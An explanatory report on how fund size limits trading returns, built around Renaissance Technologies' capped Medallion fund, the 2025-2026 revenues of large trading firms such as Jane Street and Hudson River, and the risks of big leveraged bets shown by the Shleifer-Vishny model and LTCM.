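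Reuter (2025), in *Discussion of Remeasuring Scale in Active Management*, points out that part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure size. Some use dollars, which assumes that each extra $1 billion does the same harm to any fund. Others use logarithms, which assumes that each doubling does the same harm, whether from $100 million to $200 million or from $10 billion to $20 billion. In the earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues found that including institutional accounts cut the estimated harm per dollar by about half in one test but hardly changed the estimated harm per doubling. Because mutual funds and their matching accounts tend to grow together, earlier studies had attributed to mutual fund dollars some of the harm done by the institutional money.

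Results also vary between markets. *Scale Diseconomies and Capacity in Fund Management* (O'Neill, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that both fund size and industry size lowered returns in global shares, emerging markets, and large and small Australian companies. Funds that bought small Australian companies earned the most when the funds themselves were small, but lost their advantage fastest as they grew. An earlier study of 27 countries, by Ferreira and colleagues, found that larger size lowered returns for US funds but not for funds elsewhere.

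### Hedge funds and missing records

Most of the hedge fund studies that O'Neill and colleagues review find that alpha falls as funds grow or take in new money, though one found large differences between strategies. Naik, Ramadorai and Strömqvist (2007) looked at whole strategies instead of individual funds and found that inflows preceded falls in alpha in four of eight. That timing fits a capacity limit, but it doesn't prove that the inflows caused the falls, because investors tend to move into a strategy after its best years, when returns might have declined anyway.

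Forsberg, Gallagher and Warren (2022) found that hedge funds' capacity limits were related to the total amount of money in similar strategies. A small fund can therefore reach its limit if enough others are making the same trades.

Hedge fund records are less reliable than those of mutual funds because managers choose whether to send their results to a database. A firm might start five small funds with its own money, close the four that do badly and report only the winner, along with its past returns. The database would then overstate how well small funds do, and so overstate how much returns fall as funds grow. O'Neill and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own data, which managers also supplied voluntarily.

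Databases that omit failed funds also exaggerate average skill. If eight funds earn an alpha of 2% and two lose 10% and close, the true average is −0.4%, but the survivors' average is 2%. Berk and van Binsbergen avoided this problem by buying every monthly edition of Morningstar's database from 1995 onwards, because nobody could remove a failed fund from an edition that customers already had.

### Estimating the limit for an exceptional forecaster

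The averages give a very wide range for how much an exceptional forecaster could make. The estimate by Pástor and colleagues implies that returns fall by 0.25 percentage points a year for each extra $1 billion. If that held at every size, a forecaster with an alpha of 20% on the first dollar would make the most, $4 billion a year, by trading $40 billion. But the data are also consistent with a decline about four times as steep, which would cut the best size to about $9 billion and the profit to about $0.9 billion a year. They are equally consistent with no decline, in which case neither size nor profit would have a limit.

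Berk and Green's model gives a rough idea of how rare such a forecaster would be. Skill in the model follows a bell curve, and about one manager in 740 has an alpha above 24.5% on the first dollar. A manager with an alpha of 24.5% would make about 14 times the profit of one with the average alpha of 6.5%, if trading costs rose with size in the same way for both. But Berk and Green fitted the curve to ordinary funds, so it is weak evidence of how good the very best forecasters can be.

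An exceptional forecaster might also trade differently from a typical fund manager. Someone whose forecasts cover only the next day would reach capacity with much less money. But the industry's growth should hurt a trader less if nobody else has the same forecasts.

Some of the best traders may not appear in these studies. In Berk and Green's model, the manager needs investors' money and takes the profit as fees. But traders with enough money of their own do not need clients, and a fund closed to new money, such as Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, has little reason to advertise its returns.

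## What does Renaissance Technologies' capped Medallion fund show?

The Medallion fund has one of the best long-term records in finance, and its owners have deliberately kept it small. People often take this as proof that markets limit how much even the best forecaster can make. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former US government codebreaker, founded Renaissance Technologies, the firm that runs the fund, in 1982.

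### How Medallion stayed small

Medallion opened in 1988 and had two mixed years. In 1990, once it traded only on short-term forecasts, it returned 56% after fees (Oster and Burton, 2024, *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds*). Simons believed the fund's algorithms would stop working if it grew too large. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993 and removed outside investors in 2005, leaving only employees. The fund also paid out its profits every year, which kept it at around $10 billion.

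Other accounts give different dates. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches... Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) says the fund has been closed to external capital since 1993, which is true of new money, but existing clients stayed for another twelve years. *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (Rekenthaler, 2017) dates their removal to 2006 and credits Bloomberg, but later Bloomberg articles say 2005. One of these, which The Wealth Advisor ran as *Renaissance Suffers $11 Billion Exodus With Meager Quant Returns* (2021), adds that Simons had found returns suffered beyond a certain size.

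The cap has no single starting date because the fund's limit rose over time. In *Transcript Greg Zuckerman* (Ritholtz, 2019), Gregory Zuckerman, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Simons, says that Medallion managed about $800 million in the mid-1990s. Whyte reports that the fund stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018, although it returned more than 29% after fees in each of those years. Rekenthaler's figure of $3.5 billion for 2017 conflicts with Whyte's and is probably out of date.

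### What the returns come to in dollars

Zuckerman's book, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), made Medallion's yearly returns public. According to FA Mag's summary, the fund returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.1% after fees from 1988 to 2018. It made about $104.5 billion in trading profits, an average of $3.4 billion a year, but most of that came after the fund had grown. Zuckerman told Ritholtz that it was making $7 billion or $8 billion a year. If it made that much each year from 2010 to 2018, those nine years account for about two-thirds of the total. A mutual fund at the 99th percentile in Berk and van Binsbergen's study added about $94 million a year. At $7 billion or $8 billion a year, Medallion was making roughly 50 times as much, after allowing for inflation.

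According to Whyte, the finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 earning these returns would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, compared with $1,910 in the US stock market. Someone who knew at the start of every month whether shares would beat safe government bills, and always bought the better of the two, would have ended up with $331,288.

Cornell's figure implies compound growth of 63.3% a year, slightly less than the average yearly return of 66.1% because returns varied from year to year. It also assumes that investors could leave all their profits in the fund. The table shows what would have happened to the whole fund if it had started with $800 million at the end of 1995 and kept everything it made:

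| End of year | Growing 63.3% a year, before fees | Growing 39% a year, after fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $9.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2005 | $108 billion | $22 billion |
| 2010 | $1.25 trillion | $112 billion |
| 2015 | $14.5 trillion | $580 billion |
| 2018 | $63 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

In the first column, the fund would have had to make about $790 billion in 2011, roughly a hundred times its real profit, and other investors would have had to lose that much to it. By the end of 2018, the fund would have held assets worth about three times the yearly output of the US economy. Price impact would have stopped this growth long before then.

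Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, argue against compounding the fund's yearly returns. From the fund's size and trading profits, they estimate compound growth of 32.6% a year before fees. If a $10 billion fund earns 60% every year for ten years, pays out all the profit, and its owners keep the payouts as cash, their wealth grows from $10 billion to $70 billion, or about 21% a year. The lower estimate can therefore be the correct growth rate of the owners' wealth without contradicting the reported returns.

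Guo and Liu also calculate that Simons's own wealth grew by 25.6% a year over 33 years. This is a weaker guide to the fund's performance, because Simons gave a lot of money away.

### Many small bets with borrowed money

Renaissance has never published its methods, and Zuckerman told Ritholtz that employees sign 40-page agreements not to disclose them, but former employees have described the general approach. Medallion owns about 4,000 stocks and has sold another 4,000 short, so it does not depend on the market rising. Its models look for relationships between groups of stocks that have repeated in the past. The fund holds a position for about two days on average, and sometimes for two weeks.

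Medallion's advantage on each trade is tiny. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. If every trade gains or loses the same amount, the average profit per trade is 1.5% of that amount.

A small advantage can produce steady returns if there are enough independent bets. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) estimates Medallion's Sharpe ratio at about 2.72 from its yearly returns. By Grinold's law, a trader who is right 50.75% of the time needs about 33,000 independent bets a year to reach that ratio. A US Senate subcommittee found that Renaissance made 26 million to 39 million trades a year on average, according to Institutional Investor's *The Morning Brief The Secret to Medallion’s Returns Leverage*. If both estimates are right, the fund gets roughly one independent bet from every thousand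 trades, partly because it splits each order into many pieces that depend on the same forecast.

Leverage turns these small profits into large percentage returns. Peter Brown, then co-chief executive, told the subcommittee that without borrowing the models produced "modest returns with very low volatility". The subcommittee found that Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested, a leverage of 18. Zuckerman said that the $10 billion fund could hold more than $100 billion of positions when opportunities looked good. Institutional Investor (2021) reported that a regulatory filing put Medallion's assets, including leverage, at $34.8 billion at the end of 2020. These figures may be consistent, because a fund can borrow less than its lenders allow.

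If the fund held $100 billion of positions all year and replaced them every two days, it would open about $12.5 trillion of positions a year, and a $7 billion profit would be less than 6 cents per $100 of positions opened. With $35 billion of positions, the profit would be 16 cents per $100. Either way, a small rise in trading costs would remove much of the profit. Zuckerman told Ritholtz that Renaissance is unusually good at predicting how its own orders will move prices. It also combines all its signals in one model, so it can cancel opposing orders before they reach the market.

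### Are the reported returns real?

Cornell was "dumbfounded" by the record, which has no losing years before fees. He found no convincing explanation for it in ordinary investment risks. Luck is not a plausible explanation either, because by Farmer's rule, a Sharpe ratio of 2.72 over 31 years is about 15 standard deviations better than random trading. If the figures are accurate, the fund's returns came from skill.

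But the figures come mainly from Zuckerman's reconstruction. Simons said that the SEC examined Renaissance after Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in 2008 and found nothing, but he founded the firm and is not an independent source. The Senate investigation provides better support. *Renaissance Avoided More Than $6 Billion Tax, Senators Say*, in Accounting Today, reports that the subcommittee thought Renaissance's use of certain financial products may have helped it avoid more than $6 billion in taxes. The firm could only have owed that much if it had made very large profits.

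Some experts find Medallion less mysterious. A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that it is a technology business that needs some capital but not a lot, and that Cornell should have compared it with high-frequency trading firms. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, attributed its success to low trading costs, staff who stay and keep the firm's secrets, and discipline in limiting the fund's size. Zuckerman emphasised that the fund can borrow cheaply because its returns are so steady.

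These explanations suggest that the dollar profit is a better measure of Medallion's skill than its 66% return. If the fund had held the same positions with twice as much of its own money and less borrowing, its percentage return would have been about half as high, but it would have made nearly the same profit.

### Why the firm's other funds did worse

Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors. The Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) opened in 2005 and Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha (RIDA) in 2012. Results from Whyte and Institutional Investor (2021) show how far apart the funds can be:

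| Year | Medallion | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 82.4% | −16% | not yet open |
| 2018 | 76% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 2020 | 76% | −22.6% | −33.6% |

The outside funds' figures for 2020 run to 25 December. Institutional Investor does not say whether Medallion's 76% return that year was before or after fees. On $10 billion, 76% before fees would be a profit of $7.6 billion. If the 76% was after the fund's fees of 5% of assets and 44% of profits, its trading made about $14 billion before fees.

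The gap between Medallion and Renaissance's other funds is sometimes narrower. In 2016, according to Rekenthaler, RIEF gained 21.5%, RIDA 10.7% and Medallion 25%. Medallion gained more than 29% by Whyte's figures.

The main difference is the funds' time horizon. A Medallion investor told Institutional Investor that RIEF holds its positions for six months to a year and shares little with Medallion beyond its software and senior managers. In 2020, the pandemic and government stimulus moved prices in ways not seen in the models' data. Medallion also had huge gains and losses in March, but it could adapt because it replaces its positions every few days, while RIEF was still holding positions based on the old patterns.

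Strategies that trade slowly can take in more money, as the square-root law predicts. At the end of 2020, Renaissance's other funds, which trade more slowly than Medallion, had regulatory assets of about $96 billion, nearly three times Medallion's. But this extra capacity adds little profit without good forecasts. One of those funds, RIEF, returned 8.05% a year from 2005 to 2020, compared with 9.6% for the S&P 500. Clients withdrew or asked to withdraw $11.2 billion from the outside funds between December 2020 and June 2021.

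The outside funds have done better recently. In October 2026, RIEF gained 6% and RIDA gained 4.6%, bringing their returns for the year to 12.3% and 22.4%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*. Many quantitative funds lost about 1% that month. These returns don't include Medallion's, which have mostly been secret in recent years. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* cited 2020 as the only recent year for which Medallion's return was known.

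### Why keep the fund at $10 billion?

The removal of outside investors is good evidence that Medallion could earn its usual returns on only a limited amount of money. In a year when the fund earned 60%, an outsider with $1 billion in it would have paid $292 million in fees. Simons gave up that income, which makes sense if the outsider's money was taking up capacity that employees could use, because each $1 billion of that capacity would have earned them and the firm $600 million in such a year. If the fund could have earned the same return on any amount of money, the firm would have done better to keep the outsiders and charge them.

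Medallion's high return doesn't show that the fund had room to grow. Suppose the first dollar in the fund earns 130% a year, and the average return falls in a straight line to 66% as the fund grows to $10 billion. The last dollar then adds only two cents a year to the fund's profit, and the owners would do better to put it in an index fund. Managers in Berk and Green's model keep accepting clients' money because they earn fees on it, but Medallion's owners would dilute their own returns by doing the same.

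The $10 billion is only the fund's own money, though, while capacity depends on the total size of its positions, including those funded by borrowing. The owners might have wanted to borrow less and take less risk. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* estimates that Medallion used about 7% of the Kelly-optimal leverage, the amount that would make its wealth grow fastest in the long run. On that estimate, it could have held positions about 15 times as large.

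Renaissance's managers have been cautious. During the quant quake of August 2007, Simons overrode the models and sold shares, according to Jewish Insider's *In new book, Greg Zuckerman tells the story of hedge fund manager* (2019). Some people complained that the funds would have made more if he had left the models alone. Brown told the Senate subcommittee that many financial institutions had failed because they trusted their models too much.

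But the Kelly estimate leaves out price impact. By the square-root law, positions 15 times as large would raise the average cost of impact nearly fourfold. If impact already takes more than about a quarter of Medallion's edge, positions that large would eliminate the edge entirely. An owner willing to take more risk could probably have made more money, but far less than 15 times as much.

A shortage of loans may also have limited the fund. When Medallion increased its size by 10% in 2021, to roughly $11 billion, it asked its investors for more capital instead of paying them their usual quarterly distribution. One investor told Institutional Investor that this usually meant the fund had found more opportunities, and suspected that it had also found partners willing to provide more leverage. But a fund that can't borrow enough can invest its profits instead of paying them out. Medallion paid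 out billions of dollars a year, so a shortage of loans probably wasn't the main limit for most of its history.

Larger orders would be easier for rivals to notice and copy, which gives the owners another reason to keep Medallion small. Zuckerman told Ritholtz that Renaissance works to keep rivals from detecting its trades. The owners might therefore cap the fund below the size that would make the most money this year, because trading more would shorten the life of its signals. The market would still be limiting the fund's size, but through alpha decay as well as price impact.

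Medallion may have reached the capacity of its current methods, but better methods could raise that capacity. In the early 1990s the fund traded mostly commodities, currencies and bonds, and its attempts to trade shares kept failing. In 1995 Simons gave Mercer and Brown six months to make the share-trading system work. A junior colleague, David Magerman, then found that a line of code was using a fixed value for the S&P 500 instead of updating it. At the time, the system was trading $30 million or $40 million. Once Renaissance had fixed the error, trading shares let Medallion invest much more money, and the fund eventually grew to more than ten times its earlier size. A cap set in 1994 would have understated how much the same people could invest a few years later.

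The cap also applies to only one kind of trading, forecasting small price differences over a few days. Some market makers earn more than Medallion by other methods. A trader who forecasts well over several months could use far more money, but RIEF's results suggest that Renaissance is much worse at forecasting over that period, so Medallion's cap cannot show how much such a trader would make.

Medallion's example also doesn't set a firm limit on what someone could earn by doing the same kind of trading better. Suppose a rival had Medallion's signals but was right 51.5% of the time instead of 50.75%, doubling its edge. In Kyle's model, where market makers know about the improvement and respond, a profit of $7 billion would rise to $14 billion. Under the square-root law, it could rise to $56 billion if market makers didn't respond and orders stayed below a tenth of daily volume.

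## How much do trading firms earn from markets in a year?

Medallion's $7 billion or $8 billion a year is a small part of what professional traders take out of markets. The research company Crisil Coalition Greenwich estimates that in 2025 trading firms other than banks had revenue of $114 billion and banks' trading desks had $260.7 billion (Hedgeweek, *Non-bank trading firms surge*, 2026). Only some of this money comes from better analysis. Trading firms also earn it by serving customers, taking risks and owning stakes in companies that become more valuable.

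Three market makers earned more than half of the $114 billion. Sen, a Reuters reporter, wrote in April 2026 that Jane Street made $39.6 billion in 2025, Hudson River Trading about $12.3 billion and Citadel Securities about $12.2 billion. Jane Street made more than JPMorgan's trading desks, which made $35.8 billion. Its revenue came to about $11 million for each of its 3,500 employees.

Revenue is what trading brings in before a firm pays its staff and most of its other costs, and profit is what remains for the owners. Revenue is closer to what traders take out of markets, because a good analyst's salary is part of what the analysis earned.

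### Revenue and profit in 2026

All three firms passed their 2025 revenue within the first nine months of 2026. The figures below are in billions of dollars:

| | 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street, revenue | 39.6 | 16.1 | about 40 | — |
| Jane Street, profit | — | 10.3 | — | — |
| Hudson River, revenue | 12.3 | 6.4 | 11.4 | 3 to 4 |
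| Hudson River, profit | — | 4.2 | 7.4 | — |
| Citadel Securities, revenue | 12.2 | about 4.5 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| Citadel Securities, profit | — | — | 3.3 | — |

A rough calculation puts Jane Street's second-quarter revenue at $37 billion to $44 billion. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reported that the firm had made more than $40 billion for the year by mid-August, even after losing about $15 billion in July. According to Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures sees Jane Street take $15bn July*, the loss left the year's revenue about 25% below its late-June peak. That peak was $60 billion if the $15 billion loss was a quarter of it, or about $53 billion if the remaining $40 billion was three-quarters of it. Subtracting the $16.1 billion that Sen reported for the first quarter gives the second-quarter range.

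The revenue figures for Hudson River's first two quarters come from two Hedgeweek articles, *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* and *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Davies (2026), in *Morning Coffee*, links to a Bloomberg report that put the firm's revenue for nine months above $21 billion, which leaves $3 billion to $4 billion for the third quarter. The second-quarter figures for Citadel Securities come from Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*, and the third-quarter figure comes from Sing Tao Daily's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026).

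The share of revenue that becomes profit varies a lot between firms. Hudson River kept about 65% as profit in both quarters and Jane Street kept 64% in the first, but Citadel Securities kept only 45% in the second. Virtu, a smaller firm that gets 85% of its revenue from market making, kept 24% of its $1.19 billion in second-quarter revenue (Chmiel, 2026, *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*). If trading firms as a whole kept between 45% and 65% of their revenue in 2025, their profit was between $51 billion and $74 billion.

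Virtu is publicly traded, so it has to publish its results. Most of the figures for the three larger firms come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and such figures may become scarcer. Jane Street has moved more of its borrowing to private lenders, accepting higher interest costs so that it can disclose less, according to *“AI股神”爆仓拖累，Jane Street7月巨亏150亿* from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

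### Hedge funds, and what investors pay

Hedge funds make similar sums, though researchers count them differently. LCH Investments, which invests clients' money in hedge funds, ranks managers by the dollars they have made for investors, after fees, since they opened. At the end of 2024, Citadel, the hedge fund firm Ken Griffin founded before Citadel Securities, was first with about $83 billion since 1990. Its best year was 2022, when it made about $16 billion. The top twenty managers together made about $94 billion in 2024.

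These gains include the ordinary return on whatever the funds hold, so they are not the same as alpha. LCH also counts gains after fees, which leaves out the managers' share of the profit.

Adding hedge funds' gains to trading firms' revenue can also count the same dollars twice. Jane Street, for example, owns a stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI companies, so when that fund's investments rise, the gain can appear in both totals.

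In *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008), the economist Kenneth French added up what investors paid in fees, expenses and trading costs to invest in US shares, and subtracted what they would have paid if they had all invested passively. From 1980 to 2006, the difference averaged 0.67% of the market's value a year. In a market worth $50 trillion, that would be $335 billion a year.

Fees have fallen since then, so the percentage is probably smaller today. If active investors hold $30 trillion of the $50 trillion, Elm Wealth's more recent estimate of 0.6 percentage points comes to $180 billion a year. But that estimate covers only fund expenses, while French also counted trading costs.

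French's estimate measures how much investors are willing to spend trying to beat the market, and much of that money goes to managers who fail. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, spending and gains would be about equal, but real investors often keep paying for research that earns nothing. French's total is therefore a poor guide to what good forecasters make.

### How much of the income comes from prediction?

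According to Crisil Coalition Greenwich, $30.2 billion of the trading firms' 2025 revenue came from market making. The other $84.3 billion came from trading and investing with the firms' own money, which includes forecasting prices, bearing risk and owning stakes in private companies.

Market making takes some analysis, because a firm that misjudges what a share is worth will lose money to customers who know better. But much of the income depends on who the customers are. In the earlier example, where one customer in ten knew whether a share was worth $98 or $102, a market maker had to sell at $100.20 to break even. If only one in a hundred knows, it breaks even at $100.02. A firm that receives orders from this less informed group can sell to them at $100.15, which is less than they would pay in a market with more informed traders, and still expect to make 13 cents a share.

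Most individual investors are customers of that kind, and Citadel Securities handles more than a third of their share trades in the United States, according to Sing Tao Daily. A rival with better forecasts would still have to persuade brokers to send it those orders.

Results in 2026 also suggest that market makers earn a lot from something other than foresight. Davies points out that they did very well while quantitative funds, which hire the same kinds of mathematicians and physicists, did very badly. Prices swung up and down without going far in either direction. Market makers bought from investors who were selling in a panic, then sold to them when they changed their minds. If prices had kept moving one way, market makers would have been left with losing positions. The comparison isn't perfect, since many of those funds forecast over longer periods, and the year's sudden reversals did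 more damage to longer-term forecasts.

Quadrature Capital, a London firm that trades only its founders' money, is a better example of income that comes almost entirely from prediction. It uses machine learning to forecast share prices over hours or days. According to Hedgeweek's *London quant fund Quadrature generates $8.7bn in trading profits*, it made $8.7 billion in its latest reported year with 246 employees, or about $35 million per employee. Medallion made nearly as much each year in the 2010s by similar methods. Together, these two firms can make about $16 billion a year while doing little except forecasting prices, and there are other such firms.

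Jane Street's own-account trading is harder to classify. Sen reported that strategies with holding periods of several minutes to days contributed to its record first quarter, and much of what they earned probably came from prediction. But the firm also held large amounts of AI-related and Asian shares in 2026, and some of its earnings on such holdings are the ordinary return for bearing market risk. Jensen's equation could separate this return from alpha, but applying it would require the firm's positions and monthly results.

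Jane Street's 2025 revenue also includes gains on stakes in private companies like the AI company Anthropic, in which it invested early. Revenue was $17.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with record USD10.1b trading haul*, and $6.83 billion in the third quarter, according to Investing.com's *Jane Street and Citadel Q3 revenues at record levels* (2025), an average of about $8 billion a quarter. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) put the last quarter at $15.5 billion and noted that rising valuations of private companies were lifting the firm's profits. The increase of about $7.5 billion over the earlier average may have come partly from private stakes and partly from busy markets.

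Jane Street's gain on Anthropic belongs in its accounts, but it is little evidence of how much anyone can make by predicting prices in public markets. Picking Anthropic early may well have taken good analysis, but a private company's value can rise without any other trader losing money, and nobody could have repeated the investment thousands of times. The gain is also only an estimate until an owner sells.

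A cautious estimate of what better analysis earned these firms in 2025 therefore runs from billions of dollars to some way below $114 billion. It is worth billions a year to Quadrature alone, while the $114 billion also includes payments for service, ordinary returns on risk, and private stakes. No public figures divide the $84.3 billion any further.

### Why the largest firms outgrew Medallion

Jane Street made more profit in the first three months of 2026 than Medallion usually makes in a year. Jane Street's other sources of income explain part of the difference, but it also does more of Medallion's kind of business than Medallion does.

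Jane Street trades in more places. Sen counts more than 200 trading venues that it can access directly, and it trades shares, bonds, options, commodities, currencies and ETFs, which are funds that trade like shares. Each market has its own noise traders, so a firm that enters a new market can earn more without having to earn more from its existing ones. Quadrature plans to do the same by expanding from shares into futures, options and currencies.

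The firms also hold positions for longer than they used to. Hudson River began with very fast trading and has added slower strategies, while Jane Street holds some positions for weeks or months. Slower trading can make more money in total but earns less on each dollar, so it suits a firm with plenty of capital.

These firms have been building up that capital. Medallion usually paid out its profits, whereas Hudson River had about $20 billion of trading capital at the end of March 2026. Its revenue that quarter was $6.4 billion, about 32% of its trading capital. Jane Street has no outside shareholders and keeps much of what it earns. In August it also issued $14.6 billion of bonds, mainly to replace older debt, though Doherty and colleagues report that the refinancing also let it pay for technology and expand its strategies. A Chinese report, JRJ's *华尔街顶级做市商为何踩中AI投资巨雷？* (2026), says that Jane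 Street told lenders in its debt documents to expect more long-term bets like those hedge funds make.

Volatility has helped all trading firms, because it can raise profits even when forecasts become no more accurate. If prices swing twice as far and forecasts stay equally accurate, a trader's edge doubles. Under the square-root law, the larger edge alone would multiply the best possible profit by eight, but higher volatility also raises price impact, which divides the profit by four. The profit therefore doubles. If trading volume doubles too, the profit is four times as large.

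Hudson River's revenue more than quadrupled between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and Citadel Securities' revenue more than tripled. The war in Iran and sharp swings in AI shares made markets unusually volatile, but that probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because Davies suggests that trading volumes in 2026 were not especially high. Turner Batty, a partner at Jane Street, told staff that the firm had kept improving its short-term strategies and "that trading seems more profitable than ever".

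### Did the money come from banks?

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators restricted how much risk banks could take. Trading firms moved into business that banks once dominated, such as trading ETFs and US government bonds. Banks concentrated on arranging large and complicated trades for institutions, and still earn more in total than trading firms.

Trading firms and banks both made more in 2025 than in 2024, so the amount of money to be made was not fixed. Trading firms' revenue grew by 45% and banks' by 13%, which implies totals of about $79 billion and $231 billion in 2024. Their combined revenue therefore grew by 21%, from about $310 billion to $375 billion.

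Trading firms also took a larger share of the pool, up from about 26% to 31%. With their old share, they would have made about $96 billion in 2025. Of their extra $36 billion, about $17 billion came from the growth of the pool and $19 billion from their larger share. Some of that $19 billion came from the rising value of private companies, so banks did not necessarily miss out on all of it. Banks' desks have also continued to do well. Butcher's *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts* described the third quarter of 2026 as a good one for people working in share trading.

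Hedgeweek reports that Crisil Coalition Greenwich cannot yet tell whether the rise in the firms' revenue is permanent or a temporary peak. One year of growth is not enough to tell, especially when that year was volatile.

These figures show that trading profits have no fixed ceiling. In Kyle's model, the most an informed trader can make depends on how uncertain prices are and how much noise traders trade, and both change from year to year. Firms can also add markets and slower strategies when their existing ones can't profitably take more money. But individual strategies still have limits. Quadrature returned all its outside investors' money in 2018 because it thought that managing more would lower its returns, much as Medallion had done in 2005.

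The limit on what trading firms can earn can fall as well as rise. Hudson River and Citadel Securities together made $18.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and only about $7 billion in the third, presumably with much the same staff, computers and models.

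## Can one large, correct forecast earn more than many small ones?

One correct forecast about a large event can earn more in a year than Medallion makes from millions of small trades. John Paulson's hedge fund firm made about $15 billion in 2007 by betting that risky American home loans would go bad. But the trader has to hold the bet until the event happens, and some traders with correct forecasts have run out of money first.

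### Why a slow bet has room for more money

Suppose a trader correctly expects a share with a daily volume of $1 billion and a daily volatility of 2% to rise by 50% over the next year. The trader can buy 5% of the volume every day for 100 days, or $5 billion in total. By the square-root law with Y at 1, those purchases push the price up by about 4.5%, and the trader pays on average two-thirds of that increase, or about 3%. If selling later costs the same, price impact reduces the 50% gain by about 6 percentage points, and the trader makes about $2.2 billion. The trader who forecast the same share one day ahead with an edge of 0.1% made about $52,000 a year. The $2.2 billion is a rough figure because researchers have measured the law on much smaller orders.

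The best-known slow bets also had someone on the other side who was willing to lose money. In 1992 Britain had promised to keep the pound within a fixed range against the German mark. George Soros's Quantum Fund expected Britain to abandon that promise, so it borrowed pounds and sold about $10 billion worth. The Bank of England was buying pounds to support the price, so the fund could sell a huge amount without pushing the price down much. Britain stopped defending the range on 16 September, the pound fell, and the fund made about $1 billion.

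Paulson bought insurance that would pay out if bonds backed by risky home loans defaulted. The insurance cost roughly 1% of the insured amount each year, because the banks and insurers selling it thought defaults were very unlikely. If Paulson had been wrong, his funds would have lost only what they paid for the insurance. Soros's risk was also limited, because the pound was already near the bottom of its range and was unlikely to rise.

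One large bet is much less reliable than many small ones. In the earlier example of Grinold's law, a trader whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.05 with the outcomes reached an information ratio of 1 by making 400 independent bets a year. A trader who makes one bet a year with a correlation of 0.5 has a ratio of only 0.5, and by Farmer's rule it would take 16 years to tell this trader's skill from luck. Soros and Paulson are famous because they won, and nobody has a full list of the people who made equally bold bets and lost. One of Paulson's main funds lost about half its value in 2011.

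### Right in the end, but ruined first

Arbitrage means buying something cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) pointed out in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that in practice this usually takes both risk and capital, though textbooks define it as needing neither. The specialists who do it trade with other people's money. Their investors can't easily tell whether a loss came from bad luck or a bad trader, so they judge by results and withdraw money after losses.

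In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund's money after a price change is

F₂ = F₁ − a × D₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁)

F₁ is the money the fund starts with, and D₁ is how much of it is invested. The price moves from p₁ to p₂, and *a* measures how strongly clients react to losses. If *a* is 1, the fund loses only what its investments lose. If *a* is more than 1, clients also withdraw money after a loss.

Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $80, and a fund puts all of its $100 million into it. Noise traders then push the price down to $60, which leaves the fund with $75 million. If a is 2, clients withdraw $25 million, and the fund has to sell a third of its shares to pay them. The share is now a much better purchase, because a buyer at $60 will gain 67% when it reaches $100, but the fund has only half of its original money. When the price does reach $100, the fund's total profit for all its clients,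 including those who left, is about $8 million. It would have been $25 million if nobody had withdrawn.

Borrowing makes the same mispricing much more dangerous. Suppose the fund adds $200 million of borrowed money to its own $100 million and buys $300 million of shares, a leverage of 3.

1. At $60, the shares are worth $225 million. The fund still owes $200 million, so only $25 million of its own money is left and its leverage has risen to 9.
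2. Its lenders insist on a leverage of 3. The fund sells $150 million of shares and repays them.
3. The price rises to $100, as the fund predicted. Its remaining $75 million of shares become worth $125 million.
4. After repaying the last $50 million of debt, the fund has $75 million. It has lost a quarter of its money on a forecast that was right.

If the lenders had waited, the fund would have made $75 million. The example also leaves out price impact. Selling $150 million of shares would have pushed the price below $60, and a price of about $53 would have wiped out the fund.

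Traders who know this can happen will hold some money back, which leaves the price wrong for longer. Shleifer and Vishny concluded that arbitrage may be weakest when prices are furthest from their true values, because that is when arbitrageurs have lost the most. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran uses the term "truncation risk" for a similar problem, in which debt can force an investor to sell before the price moves as forecast (Opalesque, 2026).

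Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, ran into this problem a year after Shleifer and Vishny's paper. It bought bonds that looked cheap and sold short similar bonds that looked expensive, expecting the prices to come together. The gaps were tiny, so at the start of 1998 it used about $4.7 billion of its own money to hold more than $120 billion of assets. Russia defaulted in August, frightened investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened. Other firms with the same positions were selling too. LTCM lost more than $4 billion in a few months, and in September fourteen banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund to prevent a disorderly collapse. Many of the gaps later narrowed, and the rescuers got their money back with a modest profit.

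### How much leverage is too much?

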